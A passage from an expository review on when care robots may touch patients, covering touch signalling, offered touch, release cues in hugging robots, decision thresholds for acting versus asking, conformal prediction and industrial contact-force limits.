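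Everyone in the experiment said that when the robot used only gestures to signal a touch, it was hard to tell which of two neighboring body parts it was about to touch. A hand moving towards an elbow looks much like one moving towards a forearm, at least until it is close.

The robot's own body sometimes blocked the display's image, and curved surfaces distorted it as the arm moved. Participants tended to enjoy gesture and gaze more than the display, although the difference wasn't significant. One said Mirror Skin made the robot seem less like a coworker and more like a machine giving instructions.

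The virtual robot always stopped before contact, so the experiment measured how well people understood the Mirror Skin display, not how they felt about being touched. The participants were all young and healthy, and the researchers had explained the display to them. A patient with poor eyesight might not see it, and some people with dementia no longer recognize their own reflection. The comparison also left out speech. A robot that said "I'm going to touch your left forearm with my right hand" would convey the same information in a few seconds without a new kind of skin. Mirror Skin would be most useful where speech works badly, such as in a noisy room or with a deaf patient.

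Even when a display shows a patient exactly where a robot will touch them, they may still not want to be touched. After signaling, the robot has to give the patient time to refuse, and not touch them if they do.

### Holding out an arm and waiting

In the Mirror Skin experiment, people understood an invitation to touch the robot more accurately than a warning that the robot would touch them, especially when the robot signaled with gesture and gaze. This result supports offered touch. A robot holding out its forearm shows exactly where the contact will be, so the person doesn't have to predict where a moving hand will land.

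At a hospital in Heidelberg, Leven and colleagues asked 24 healthy adults aged 68 to 88 to try several ways of taking a robot's arm. All could walk without help, and 21 were women. TIAGo Pro, a robot with two arms and a wheeled base, accompanied each person along a 10 m path and back under four conditions, in random order. In three conditions, the robot held out an arm, asked the person to take it in a particular way and waited until they had. In the fourth, they walked side by side without touching. An experimenter walked about 2 m behind and controlled the robot remotely.

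The table gives average ratings and the typical force between the person and the robot.

| Condition | Felt safe (out of 5) | Trusted the robot (out of 5) | Overall (out of 10) | Median force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | 4.83 | 4.29 | 8.62 | None |
| Hand on the robot's wrist | 4.96 | 4.75 | 8.46 | 9.0 N |
| Linked arms | 4.50 | 4.17 | 7.42 | 5.9 N |
| Forearm resting on the robot's | 4.96 | 4.46 | 8.92 | 14.3 N |

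Leven and colleagues conclude that older adults prefer gentle, stable touch to walking without contact, but their ratings only partly support this. Resting a forearm on the robot's had the highest overall score, but no contact scored slightly higher than a hand on the wrist. The differences are small, and the paper reports no significance tests for these ratings.

Linked arms scored worst on every question. People found the position uncomfortable and rigid, and they often weren't sure where to put their arm. Many only pretended to make contact, which helps explain the low force. A robot might be able to use such light contact as a sign that someone who accepts its arm may be complying with the request without wanting the contact.

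Physiological measurements were less positive than the ratings. Skin conductance responses were larger with linked arms and with forearm contact than without contact, but only when a seated rest period was the baseline. This may indicate slight stress, although the robot's warm surface could have affected the sensor on the person's hand. Heart rate didn't change significantly between the initial rest and the walks.

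The participants completed every contact themselves, so the experiment supports offering an arm but is weak evidence about a robot that takes someone's hand. It also doesn't show how many people would accept a real offer, because the researchers asked everyone to try all four conditions. In an earlier study that Leven and colleagues describe, Piezzo and Suzuki let four older people in a nursing home choose whether to touch Pepper as they walked with it, and three chose not to. Four people are too few to generalize from, and Pepper is only about 1.2 m tall, which may have made it awkward to hold. Even so, designers should plan for some people to decline a robot's arm.

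Hirano and colleagues compared offered and robot-initiated touch more directly. In some sessions Pepper held out its hand for people to touch, and in others it touched their hands. The 14 men found it more comfortable to touch the robot than to have it touch them. The 14 women showed no significant difference. Offering a hand may therefore help some people and doesn't seem to bother the others, though the sample was small.

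Block and colleagues think the offer of a hug explains why HuggieBot's users enjoyed squeezes and rubs they hadn't asked for, while many people disliked Cody's attempt at comfort. HuggieBot's users had chosen to walk into the hug, so they may have felt partly responsible for the touch that followed. This is plausible, but the robots, settings and people differed in many other ways. A fair test would have the same robot hug some people after an invitation and others without one, but hugging people without an invitation would be hard to justify.

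### Whether an offer is enough

One could argue that offering touch makes most of the work on consent signals unnecessary. The robot holds out a hand, and contact happens only if the person takes it, which shows that they wanted to. The robot therefore doesn't have to interpret a smile or a stiff shoulder.

For affective touch, this argument is mostly right. A patient can take the robot's hand if they want company, or leave it. If the robot has misjudged the moment, the patient has to put up with an outstretched hand for a few seconds, which is much less of an imposition than an unwanted pat.

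The argument fails for people who can't make the last move. A patient with paralyzed arms may want to hold the robot's hand but be unable to reach it, and someone who is half asleep or confused may not notice the robot's offer. In these cases doing nothing is neither refusal nor acceptance, so the robot can't treat an unanswered offer as permission to take the patient's hand. The robot could ask a question that the patient can answer by speaking or blinking, or call a carer who knows the patient.

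Some tasks, such as washing a back or catching someone who is falling, also require the robot to act. But many tasks can begin with an offer. The robot can hold out a towel and wait for the patient to lay an arm on it, as they might with a nurse. By doing so, the patient agrees to be wiped only if they know that the robot will then start wiping.

The same limit applies to hugs. HuggieBot's users accepted a hug by walking into its arms, but that didn't mean they accepted wherever its hands landed when it closed its arms around them. In the experiment with version 2.0, about a fifth of the 32 users complained that the hands ended up too near the neck or on the buttocks. HuggieBot 3.0 estimates a person's height to avoid this, but one tall user who didn't stand up straight still found the arms too low at times.

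The most serious objection is that an outstretched arm can pressure people into accepting touch. Most people feel rude ignoring a hand held out for a handshake, and they may feel the same about a robot's. Block and colleagues report that many users said yes every time HuggieBot asked for a hug, although they knew that it never listened. If people are this polite to a machine that can't hear them, some will probably accept a hug they don't want.

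How much pressure a patient feels to accept touch depends a lot on how the robot offers it. "Can I have a hug, please?" suggests that the robot wants a hug and that a refusal would disappoint it. TIAGo Pro's "Please place your hand on my wrist" is a polite instruction. "You can hold my hand if you like" is easier to ignore. It also helps if the robot holds its hand low and to one side, so that the hand doesn't block the patient's way.

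How long the robot should wait is harder to settle. HuggieBot 3.0 keeps its arms open indefinitely so that people don't feel rushed, which makes sense in a laboratory where they have come for a hug. A patient in bed may feel pressured by an arm that stays out for a minute. It would be better for the robot to lower its hand silently after several seconds, and not to offer again soon unless the patient asks. A patient who needs more time to move could have a longer wait set in their record.

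An offer reduces the problem of consent but doesn't remove it. It works best for someone who can move, understands what the robot is offering and can ignore the offer without feeling rude. For other people, and for most of the contact when the robot is washing someone, the robot still has to ask and watch for objections.

### Signals during contact

People can change their minds after accepting a touch, when the robot may no longer be able to see their face or arms. During a hug, the robot relies mainly on what it can sense through contact. HuggieBot 3.0 has a microphone and a pressure sensor in the inflated chamber on its back. About 4.5 times a second, its software classifies the person's action as holding still, rubbing, patting or squeezing.

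The software was 88% accurate on recordings from people whose hugs were in its training data. With 16 new people, its accuracy averaged 85.9%, but for one of them it was only 53.5%. This person squeezed very lightly, and the software also misclassified a shift of their body as a rub.

The 85.9% figure also overstates the software's accuracy. People often paused between gestures, so Block and colleagues counted "holding still" as correct at any point in a hug. Software that always output "holding still" would have scored 100%. The figure therefore doesn't show how often HuggieBot's software missed a gesture, though the software detected many, and users were delighted when it responded to them.

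It usually matters little if a robot misreads a rub and answers with a pat, but it matters more if the robot misreads a sign that the person wants to leave. People often end a hug with a couple of pats on the back. When HuggieBot 3.0 detects a pat, it responds with a squeeze 52% of the time because people in an earlier experiment liked squeezes best, so it would often tighten its hug on someone who patted to end it.

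If HuggieBot detects no gesture for 1.5 seconds during a hug, it usually starts one itself, most often a squeeze. Participants said they enjoyed this, but they had volunteered to be hugged. Someone who is rigid with discomfort would also hold still.

People can leave the hug by taking their hands off the robot's back or by leaning back against its arms, and either should make it open its arms at once. This is a large improvement on the first HuggieBot, whose users had to press a sensor at a particular place on its back. Having two cues is also useful because someone who never put their arms around the robot can still signal by leaning back.

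Leaning back to end a hug takes some strength. The robot releases a person when the torque, or turning force, on one of its arm joints exceeds 20 newton-meters. If the person's back pushes half a meter from the joint, this requires 40 newtons, about the weight of 4 kg. The threshold doubles while the robot is making a gesture, so that its own movement doesn't end the hug. A frail patient might be strong enough to end the hug normally but not during a gesture.

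Neither cue works during a squeeze of fixed length, because the software finishes the squeeze before checking whether the person wants to leave. The squeeze lasts only about two seconds, but that is when someone is most likely to want to get out. The robot may even be squeezing in response to a pat that was meant to end the hug. A robot should check for release cues continuously, even during a gesture.

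Another hugging robot failed more seriously. Block and colleagues describe how Campbell and Yamane trained it on 121 sample hugs and fitted it with 61 force sensors. When users gave it an "air hug", putting their arms around it without touching it, it trapped them until an experimenter freed them. The robot had probably learned to recognize the end of a hug from changes in contact, and these users hadn't touched it. A robot should therefore open its arms if it can't detect the expected contact.

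Letting go too early can also upset people. In Block and Kuchenbecker's *Softness, Warmth, and Responsiveness Improve Robot Hugs*, 30 people preferred a robot that released them as soon as they were ready. When HuggieBot 2.0 ended some hugs on a timer, one user complained, "he didn't want to hug me!" With HuggieBot 3.0, people who could hug as they liked stayed for 23 to 25 seconds on average, so a three-second limit would annoy most of them. Letting go too late is still worse, because a trapped user may panic, while a disappointed one can ask for another hug. Consistent with this, HuggieBot 3.0 lets go after a single high torque reading, although it averages three readings before it stops closing an arm.

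A robot that is hugging someone or holding their hand should let go when they say "stop", loosen their grip, push, pull or lean away. It should also let go if a sensor fails or its arm moves unexpectedly. When HuggieBot's arms occasionally jerked during repeated rubs or pats, the experimenters immediately released the person and asked whether they wanted to continue. The main exception to these rules is a robot that is holding someone up.

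A robot that doesn't grip at all is safer still. The people who walked with a hand or forearm resting on TIAGo Pro's arm could end the contact by lifting it off, so the robot didn't need to detect that they wanted to stop.

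## How sure the robot must be before it acts

A smile, an outstretched hand or a quiet "yes" makes it more likely that a patient wants a touch, but doesn't prove it. The robot can only estimate the probability of consent, and its designers have to decide how high that probability must be before the robot touches someone without asking. This threshold depends on how much worse an unwanted touch is than a missed one, and on how easily the robot could ask.

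### The threshold with and without a question

Suppose first that the robot can only touch the patient or hold back. Let *p* be the probability that the patient consents. If they do, a touch brings a benefit *B*, and withholding it causes a loss *M*. If they don't, a touch causes a harm *H*, and holding back costs nothing. Over many similar occasions, the average results are:

- Touching: *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*
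- Holding back: −*pM*

Touching has the better average when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B* + *M*)

With illustrative values of 1 for both *B* and *M* and 48 for *H*, an unwanted touch is 48 times as bad as a missed one, and the threshold is 48/50, or 96%. If an unwanted touch were twice as bad as a missed one, the threshold would be 50%.

Now let the robot ask, at a cost *a* for the interruption, and assume that the patient answers truthfully. The robot touches only patients who say yes, so the average result of asking is *pB* − *a*. Comparing this with the other two options gives two thresholds:

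- Asking beats touching when *p* < 1 − *a*/*H*
- Asking beats holding back when *p* > *a*/(*B* + *M*)

If the harm of asking a question is set at 0.2, the robot should hold back when *p* is below 10%, ask when *p* is between 10% and about 99.6%, and touch without asking only above that. A robot that is 97% sure should therefore touch if it has no way to ask, but should ask if it can. The upper threshold is so high because one unwanted touch does as much harm as 240 questions, so skipping the question makes sense only if fewer than one patient in 240 would have said no.

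Even this threshold allows a fair number of mistakes. A robot that makes 250 separate touches a day, each with a 99.6% chance of consent, will average one unwanted touch a day. If the errors are independent, it will make no unwanted touches on only a little more than a third of days. At 96%, it would average ten a day.

With these values, the robot should not ask at any probability if the burden of a question exceeds 1.92. The burden might be that high for a patient who finds speaking exhausting or who has already answered nine questions in the past hour. The robot then has to use the 96% threshold or find a less burdensome way to ask, such as holding out a towel.

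### Where the analysis comes from

The choice between acting, asking and waiting goes back to office software. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It opened the calendar if the probability was high, asked the user first if it was moderate, and did nothing if it was low. Horvitz derived the two thresholds by comparing expected utilities, as above.

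Horvitz also showed that the thresholds should change with the situation. Interrupting someone absorbed in another task does more harm, so the program should be surer before it acts. It can be less sure when a user is in a hurry, because failing to help does more harm then. A care robot should be surer before touching a patient who is dozing, because an unexpected hand on the arm is more frightening in that state.

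Another of Horvitz's principles was to do less when uncertain. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. A robot that isn't sure whether a patient wants their arm washed can put the cloth within reach.

In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) applies this analysis to instructions, using a program that decides whether a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The program assigns a penalty of 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 2 for asking about an unsafe one, and 1 for asking needlessly about a clear one. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot should carry it out only when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%.

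Across six configurations of three small language models, the program carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. But it also hesitated more, carrying out 72% of the clear household instructions at once, compared with 92% when the same models simply chose an action. The tests used written instructions and scripted replies, and no robot moved, so they show that the method can make a language model more cautious but not how people would react to the extra questions.

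### When few people want the touch

Whether a detector that is right 95% of the time can meet a 96% threshold depends on the base rate, the share of people who want the touch.

Suppose 1,000 people walk past a robot in a theme park and 100 of them would like a hug. The robot's detector recognizes 95% of the people who want one (its sensitivity) and rules out 95% of those who don't (its specificity). It will pick out 95 of the 100 people who want a hug, but also 45 of the 900 who don't. Only 95 of the 140 people it picks, or 68%, want a hug.

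Raising the specificity to 99.5% cuts the false alarms to between four and five, and the probability of consent after a positive reading rises to about 95.5%. That is just short of the 96% threshold and well short of 99.6%. To reach 99.6%, the detector would have to raise no more than one false alarm for about every 2,300 people who don't want a hug.

The original detector is still useful for choosing whom to ask. The table compares four policies, using the values above and assuming truthful answers.

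| Policy for 1,000 visitors | Wanted hugs | Unwanted hugs | Questions | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hug nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Hug everyone the detector picks | 95 | 45 | 0 | −2,070 |
| Ask everyone | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | −100 |
| Ask everyone the detector picks | 95 | 0 | 140 | +62 |

Asking everyone does no better than hugging nobody, because 900 people who don't want a hug have to turn one down. If the robot asks only the people the detector picks, nearly everyone who wants a hug gets one and few others are asked.

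A positive reading from the same detector would be much more reliable on a ward where 95% of patients welcome their morning wash. It would raise the probability of consent to about 99.7%, just enough for the robot to begin without asking. Standing permission helps so much with routine washing partly because it raises this probability before the robot has looked at the patient.

### Whether the robot's confidence means anything

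These calculations are useful only if the robot's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 90% probability happen 90% of the time. Engineers can check this by collecting all the occasions when the robot estimated a 90% chance of consent and counting how often the person consented.

If 10% of theme-park visitors wanted a hug, a robot that assigned every visitor a 10% chance of wanting one would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell one visitor from another. Calibration also depends on whom the engineers studied. If half of the people in their laboratory wanted a hug, a positive reading from the detector would mean a 95% chance that the person wanted one. The robot would still report 95% in the theme park, where the true figure would be 68% because fewer people there want a hug. This mistake would be easy to make, since people who volunteer for hugging experiments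 mostly like hugs.

Asking an AI model how confident it is doesn't solve the problem. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) showed six vision-language models images of a simulated robot arm that had failed at a task and asked them to name the cause. When the arm had dropped an object, one model gave its confidence as 50 out of 100 every time. Another always gave 100, even when it answered that the cause was impossible to determine.

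The models were also poor at deciding when to ask for help. Pathak and Krishna raised the stated penalty for asking from 1 to 10, which should have made the models stop asking at some point. None of them adjusted properly, and several asked almost every time regardless of the penalty. Pathak and Krishna therefore recommend basing the decision on a model's accuracy in tests and on explicit penalties. These were fairly small open models, and larger ones may do better, but a designer would need to measure that before relying on it.

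Another common method is to ask a model the same question several times and count the answers. In Derner's experiments, ten answers from the same model were unanimous for 74% to 98% of the instructions, depending on the configuration. But one configuration unanimously judged 199 household instructions to be clear and was wrong about 38 of them. Derner got better estimates by combining the vote with the model's separate ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk, and fitting the combination to 432 correctly labelled instructions.

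Consent is harder to label, because nobody can observe willingness directly. Engineers would have to rely on what people say, perhaps in a private interview after the robot has left. If they labeled every polite "yes" as consent, they would train the robot to predict politeness instead of willingness.

Sometimes the robot can improve its estimate without bothering anyone. Pathak and Krishna let their models read the arm's force sensors for a sixth of the usual penalty for asking a question. For four of the six models, reading the sensors became the best choice once the penalty for questions was high. A care robot could similarly watch for another second to see whether a patient is awake.

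### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that works even when a model's confidence is badly calibrated. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it in a system called KnowNo. Someone might tell a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. KnowNo decides whether the robot should ask which one:

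1. Engineers collect a few hundred example scenes and label the right action in each. A language model lists possible actions and gives each a confidence score.
2. The engineers choose a target, such as 85%, and find the cut-off that the right action's score reached in slightly more than 85% of the scenes.
3. In a new scene, the robot keeps every action whose score reaches the cut-off.
4. If one action is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

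If the new scenes resemble the examples, the actions the robot keeps will include the right one at least 85% of the time. This holds even if the model is overconfident, because the cut-off is based on the scores the model gave the right actions in the examples. KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less human help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with.

KnowNo assumes that the robot can perform whatever action it chooses. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) dropped this assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, which tested a real robot arm that placed cups and inserted blocks. Their system predicts the outcomes of ten possible movements, describes them in words and adds the option "none of the above". If only that option is left, the robot asks a person to take over the arm. If several are left, it asks what the person meant. The system met its 85% coverage target on the arm, and asking for clarification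 raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points.

An 85% target is reasonable for putting cups in bins but far too low for touching people. A target of 99.6% is possible in principle, but the robot would need at least 239 labelled examples before the method could rule out any action. With fewer, it would have to ask every time. With 400 examples, the number KnowNo used, the cut-off would be set by the single example on which the model did worst.

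A more basic problem is that the guarantee doesn't limit the share of the robot's touches that are unwanted, which matters most here. The theme-park detector with 95% specificity is right about 950 of the 1,000 visitors. A robot that always acted on it would satisfy a 95% coverage guarantee without asking anyone, yet almost a third of its hugs would be unwanted. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) points out that coverage over everyone doesn't guarantee coverage for each class. Engineers can partly fix this by calibrating separately on people who didn't want the touch, which limits the share of those people the robot will touch by mistake.

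A guarantee that holds for each single decision may also not hold for a whole wash, which involves many strokes on the same arm. In *ENCP*, Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026) addressed a similar problem for simulated robots that follow directions in everyday language through buildings. They scored each route by its most difficult step, so that the guarantee covered every step. A robot that washes people could score each wash by its most difficult stroke in the same way.

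The experiment also shows that a robot may need to ask for help often to be reliable. One navigation model reached its goal on 71% of routes without help, 91% with an ask rate of 32%, and 99% with an ask rate of 69%. The helper was a computer program that always gave the right answer, so the model would probably have succeeded less often with human helpers.

Some performance measures would penalize a robot for asking this often. *PACT* (2026) proposes dividing a robot's accuracy by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. A robot that asks once before every touch and never makes a mistake would score 0.5, while one that never asks and is right 60% of the time would score 0.6. The measure may be sensible for robots that help with chores, but it counts an unwanted hug as no worse than a missed one, so it is a bad way to choose a robot that touches people.

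### New people and new places

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration examples and the new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. This assumption fails when a care robot moves from the ward where engineers calibrated it to one with older patients, thicker blankets or different customs about touch.

Feliren and colleagues found that coverage of whole routes was almost exactly on target when the calibration and test routes came from the same pool. But coverage fell below the target for five of the six combinations of model and dataset when the test routes were in unfamiliar buildings.

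Small differences between settings matter a lot when the threshold is high. According to a theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), which uses the method for a quite different purpose, coverage can fall by at most 1 percentage point if no event differs in probability by more than 1 point between the two settings. That is reassuring for an 85% target. But for a robot that touches people 250 times a day, a fall from 99.6% to 98.6% would more than triple the errors, from about one a day to three or four.

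Conditions can also change while the robot stays in the same place. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists operator behavior, worn hardware and drifting sensors among the reasons conformal guarantees don't strictly hold once a robot is in use. Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026) say in *When Environments Shift* that the guarantees collapse when the environment changes, and propose using simulated environments to account for such changes in advance. Patients may also behave differently once they know the robot.

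A change in base rate is especially easy to miss because the patients may look the same. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* reports that coverage failed when only the mix of diagnoses in the test images changed. A robot could face the same problem if it moved from a rehabilitation ward, where most patients welcome a steadying hand, to a psychiatric ward, where far fewer do.

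A robot can also ask when it doesn't need to. In two new settings, the model that had been unanimously wrong about 38 of 199 household instructions was right about all 42 instructions it unanimously judged clear. A version of Derner's program that used only the vote had learned from the household errors to treat unanimous votes as unreliable, so it asked about all 42. Unnecessary questions do much less harm than unwanted touches, but staff might respond by turning the questions off.

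The usual remedy is to recalibrate with data from each new site. This can't help with a patient the robot has never met, whose wishes may differ from everyone else's on the ward. So it is safer for the robot to ask or offer the first time, however confident it is, and to rely more on its own estimates as it gets to know the patient.

### Whether consent can have a price

Many people will object to weighing unwanted touches against benefits at all. On their view, patients have a right to decide who touches them, and a robot that violates a patient's right wrongs that patient even if the benefits to other people outweigh the harm. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, notes that philosophers most often explain the power of consent by its role in protecting autonomy.

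One objection to the simple threshold is that it can let benefits to other people justify touching a patient. If a designer counts the staff time saved by a quick wash as part of *B* and sets *B* at 50, the threshold falls from 96% to 48%, so the robot may touch a patient who probably objects. At a minimum, *B* and *M* should include only what the touch is worth to the person receiving it.

Letting the robot ask answers more of the objection than one might expect, because the upper threshold, 1 − *a*/*H*, doesn't depend on *B* or *M*. Only the burden of asking can justify skipping the question, however much good the touch would do.

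The robot must still weigh the risk of violating someone's right against the trouble of finding out what they want. Defenders of rights have to weigh these too, since a rule against any risk of unwanted touch would stop nurses from touching anyone. In *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, Bolinger (2019) argues that consent has to be observable because people would otherwise face too much moral risk in valuable interactions. In *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence*, Dougherty (2018) proposes a duty to take adequate measures to find out whether a sexual partner is willing. What counts as adequate presumably depends on how much is at stake (roughly *H*) and how hard it is to ask (roughly *a*).

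The two approaches still disagree about refusals. Imagine a patient says "no" to a pat on the hand, but the robot's software estimates a 99.7% chance that they are joking. If the robot decides only by weighing expected harms and benefits, it should go ahead. On the rights view, the refusal is final, and the robot should not look for reasons to doubt it. The rights view is more convincing here, partly because software that can overrule a "no" will sometimes do so wrongly, and partly because people need to know that the robot will respect a refusal. The robot should therefore use the threshold only when nobody has refused.

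They also disagree about touches the patient never minds. If a robot strokes a sleeping patient's hair and the patient never finds out, it is hard to identify any harm. Someone who believes in a right to decide will say the robot still wronged the patient. A designer can reflect this by giving *H* a minimum value that doesn't depend on distress. That produces the right behavior in most cases, although defenders of rights may reasonably feel it misses their point.

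### Enjoying a touch and permitting it

A robot could also use the wrong probability. Data on whether people smile during a touch is much easier to collect than data on whether they would have agreed to it, so a designer might use the probability of enjoyment instead of *p*.

Enjoyment and permission can differ widely. Few patients enjoy having a wound cleaned, but most permit it, so a robot that waited for a high chance of enjoyment would leave the wound dirty. A patient might also enjoy a hand massage but resent that the robot started without asking. Enjoyment belongs in *B* because it affects how much good a permitted touch does. Including it in *p* would let the robot treat its guess about what people like as their permission.

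### Putting a number on the harm

Any rule about when to touch implies a figure for how much worse an unwanted touch is than a missed one, though nobody knows that the right figure is 48. If a robot touches without asking at 90% confidence, and a question carries a penalty of 0.2, its designers have in effect decided that *H* is no more than 2, making an unwanted touch no worse than ten questions. Many people would find this too low, and seeing the number gives them something definite to dispute. The rewards used to train a robot also imply a confidence threshold.

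Designers can also start from the threshold. LookOut let users set its two thresholds directly, and Horvitz pointed out that such choices imply utilities even if nobody calculates them. A patient who would struggle to give a value for *H* might easily say, "Always ask before you touch my face."

An error in *H* also matters less when the robot can ask. Halving *H* from 48 to 24 lowers the upper threshold from 99.6% to 99.2%, and doubling it to 96 raises the threshold to 99.8%. The lower threshold, *a*/(*B* + *M*), doesn't depend on *H*. If designers set *H* too high, the robot will ask more questions but won't withhold touches from people who would have said yes. Derner found the same pattern when raising the penalty for unsafe instructions.

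Differences between people are a bigger problem. Suppose that among patients who don't want a pat, it does 10 units of harm to most but 800 to one in 20, perhaps because of a past assault. The average harm is then 49.5, and more than four-fifths of it falls on that small group. A designer who used the typical value of 10 would let the robot touch without asking when it was 98% sure the pat was welcome, which is far too low a threshold for the patients who would be harmed most.

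If the robot can't tell how much an unwanted touch would harm a particular patient, it should use the average harm among people who don't want the touch. Experiments on willing volunteers may underestimate this average. If a patient's record shows that touch frightens them, the robot should use a much higher estimate of harm for that patient or always ask before touching them.

The burden of asking varies too. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) notes that burdens differ between users and actions, and that answering a robot's questions is itself one. A chatty patient may enjoy the question, in which case *a* is close to zero and the robot should nearly always ask.

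### When the answer is only polite

The calculation so far assumes truthful answers, but people sometimes say yes because refusing feels rude. Let *f* be the share of unwilling people who do so. The upper threshold hardly moves, but asking now beats holding back only when

*p* > (*a* + *fH*) / (*B* + *M* + *fH*)

If one unwilling person in 20 says yes when asked, the lower threshold rises from 10% to 59%, because the robot may act on a false answer. If the robot asked all 1,000 visitors to the theme park whether they wanted a hug, 45 of those who didn't would agree out of politeness. The robot would give the same number of unwanted hugs if it relied on the detector and never asked. If it asked only the people the detector picked, it would give about two.

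Because people may say yes out of politeness, a robot should ask selectively. It should not ask for a hug from someone who shows no interest in one and then treat a reluctant "OK" as proof of consent. If the probability of consent was 10% before the robot asked, a "yes" raises it only to about 69%.

Designers can also try to reduce *f*. The robot can make it easy to decline by asking, "Would you like a hug, or shall I just wave?" It can also compare the answer with other signals, and lower its hand if the patient says yes while leaning away. These steps won't reduce *f* to zero, particularly for patients who depend on the robot, and nobody seems to have measured *f* for robots that ask to touch people.

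Robots can misunderstand honest answers as well. Pathak and Krishna used a scripted helper who gave the right answer 80% of the time, a vague one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. When they reworded the helper's replies as a person might say them, one model's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54%. Their robot could act on its own diagnosis after a vague reply, because somebody had to fix the failed task. When a touch is optional, a robot that gets a vague reply has good reason not to touch the person.

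### When holding back does more harm

When a patient is about to fall, the robot has no time to ask, and the threshold for touching is much lower. Suppose that *H* is still 48 but the harm of a missed catch is 1,000, because the patient may break a hip. The threshold is then 48/1,049, or less than 5%.

Here *p* is the chance that the patient is really falling and would want the robot to catch them. In the earlier example of a patient leaning out of bed, only one in three of the movements that the robot's software classified as falls was a real one. If nearly everyone would want to be caught in a real fall, *p* is about 33%, which is far too low for a pat on the hand but more than enough for a catch. The robot should catch the patient even if a missed fall is only about twice as bad as an unneeded grip.

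High stakes don't always entitle a robot to override people. At a threshold of 5%, the formula would allow it to grab someone who had almost certainly rejected its help. Bolinger notes that borrowing someone's mug without permission can be acceptable if it is necessary to save a life and only mildly inconveniences the owner. The need to prevent serious harm justifies the act even though the owner hasn't consented. Likewise, the danger can justify catching a patient whose wishes are unknown, but a large *M* doesn't cancel a competent patient's clear refusal to be caught.

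## How hard a robot may press or strike

A robot that is right to catch a falling patient can still hurt them by gripping too tightly or swinging its arm too fast. Engineers set force limits for both, in newtons (N). Holding up a liter of water takes about 10 N. The best-known limits come from factories, where people work beside robot arms and sometimes get in their way.

### Limits from the factory floor

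The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published these limits in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. Under its "power and force limiting" method, a robot may keep moving near people if any contact stays below a set force and pressure. The alternatives are to stop the robot, slow it as people come closer, or have a person guide it by hand.

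In February 2025, ISO revised ISO 10218-2, its standard for installing industrial robots. Annex M of the new edition repeats the specification's contact limits unchanged, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026). The revision also applies the term "collaborative" only to applications and no longer to robots themselves, since an arm that is safe while holding a towel may be dangerous while holding scissors.

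The limits depend on whether the person can move away. ISO calls contact quasi-static if the robot can clamp a body part against something else, and transient if the body part can recoil. Transient contact lasts less than half a second. Most limits are twice as high for transient contact because tissue tolerates a brief load better than a sustained one.

The table gives some of the values in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers.

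| Body region | Clamping force | Brief impact force | Clamping pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No increase | 110 N/cm² |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 120 to 170 N/cm² |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 190 to 300 N/cm² |
| Forearm and wrist | 160 N | 320 N | 180 to 190 N/cm² |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N | 160 to 210 N/cm² |

These are not gentle forces. A robot pressing on someone's chest with 140 N is like a 14 kg weight resting there.

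A contact must stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit, because the same force hurts more when it acts on a smaller area. *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) describes two impacts from a pilot study on volunteers' arms and hands. One reached 928 N but spread the load, so the pressure peaked at 80 N/cm², and the volunteer rated the pain 3. The other reached only 292 N, but the pressure peaked at 366 N/cm² and the pain was rated 4. The force limit still matters for broad or padded surfaces, which could damage deeper tissue or knock someone over without exceeding the pressure limit.

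Although there is a limit value for the face, DGUV tells designers to keep the head out of the robot's reach, even under foreseeable misuse, and never to let the robot touch the eyes or larynx. That guidance is sensible in a factory, but a robot that washes patients' faces can't follow it.

### How researchers measured pain

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz in which researchers slowly pressed a small, square-ended rod against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. Each person indicated when the pressure became painful. The limit for each point is the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the participants had begun to feel pain by the time the pressure reached it.

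The force limits are based on injury, although people often call them pain thresholds too. DGUV's research institute reviewed 180 publications to find forces that caused less than the mildest grade of injury on a standard medical scale. Behrens and Elkmann class these values as unverified.

In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) later tested the force values on 112 healthy volunteers of working age, which in Germany means 16 to 67. To test clamping, an operator turned a crank that pushed a rod into the skin at 1 mm per second. The volunteer held a switch and pressed it fully when the pressure began to hurt, which made the rod spring back. To test impacts, a pendulum struck the same spot a little faster each time until the volunteer said it hurt.

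The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so that they wouldn't tense their muscles before a blow. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because an impact there might damage important nerves. The team collected about 29,000 measurements at 28 points, and nobody was injured.

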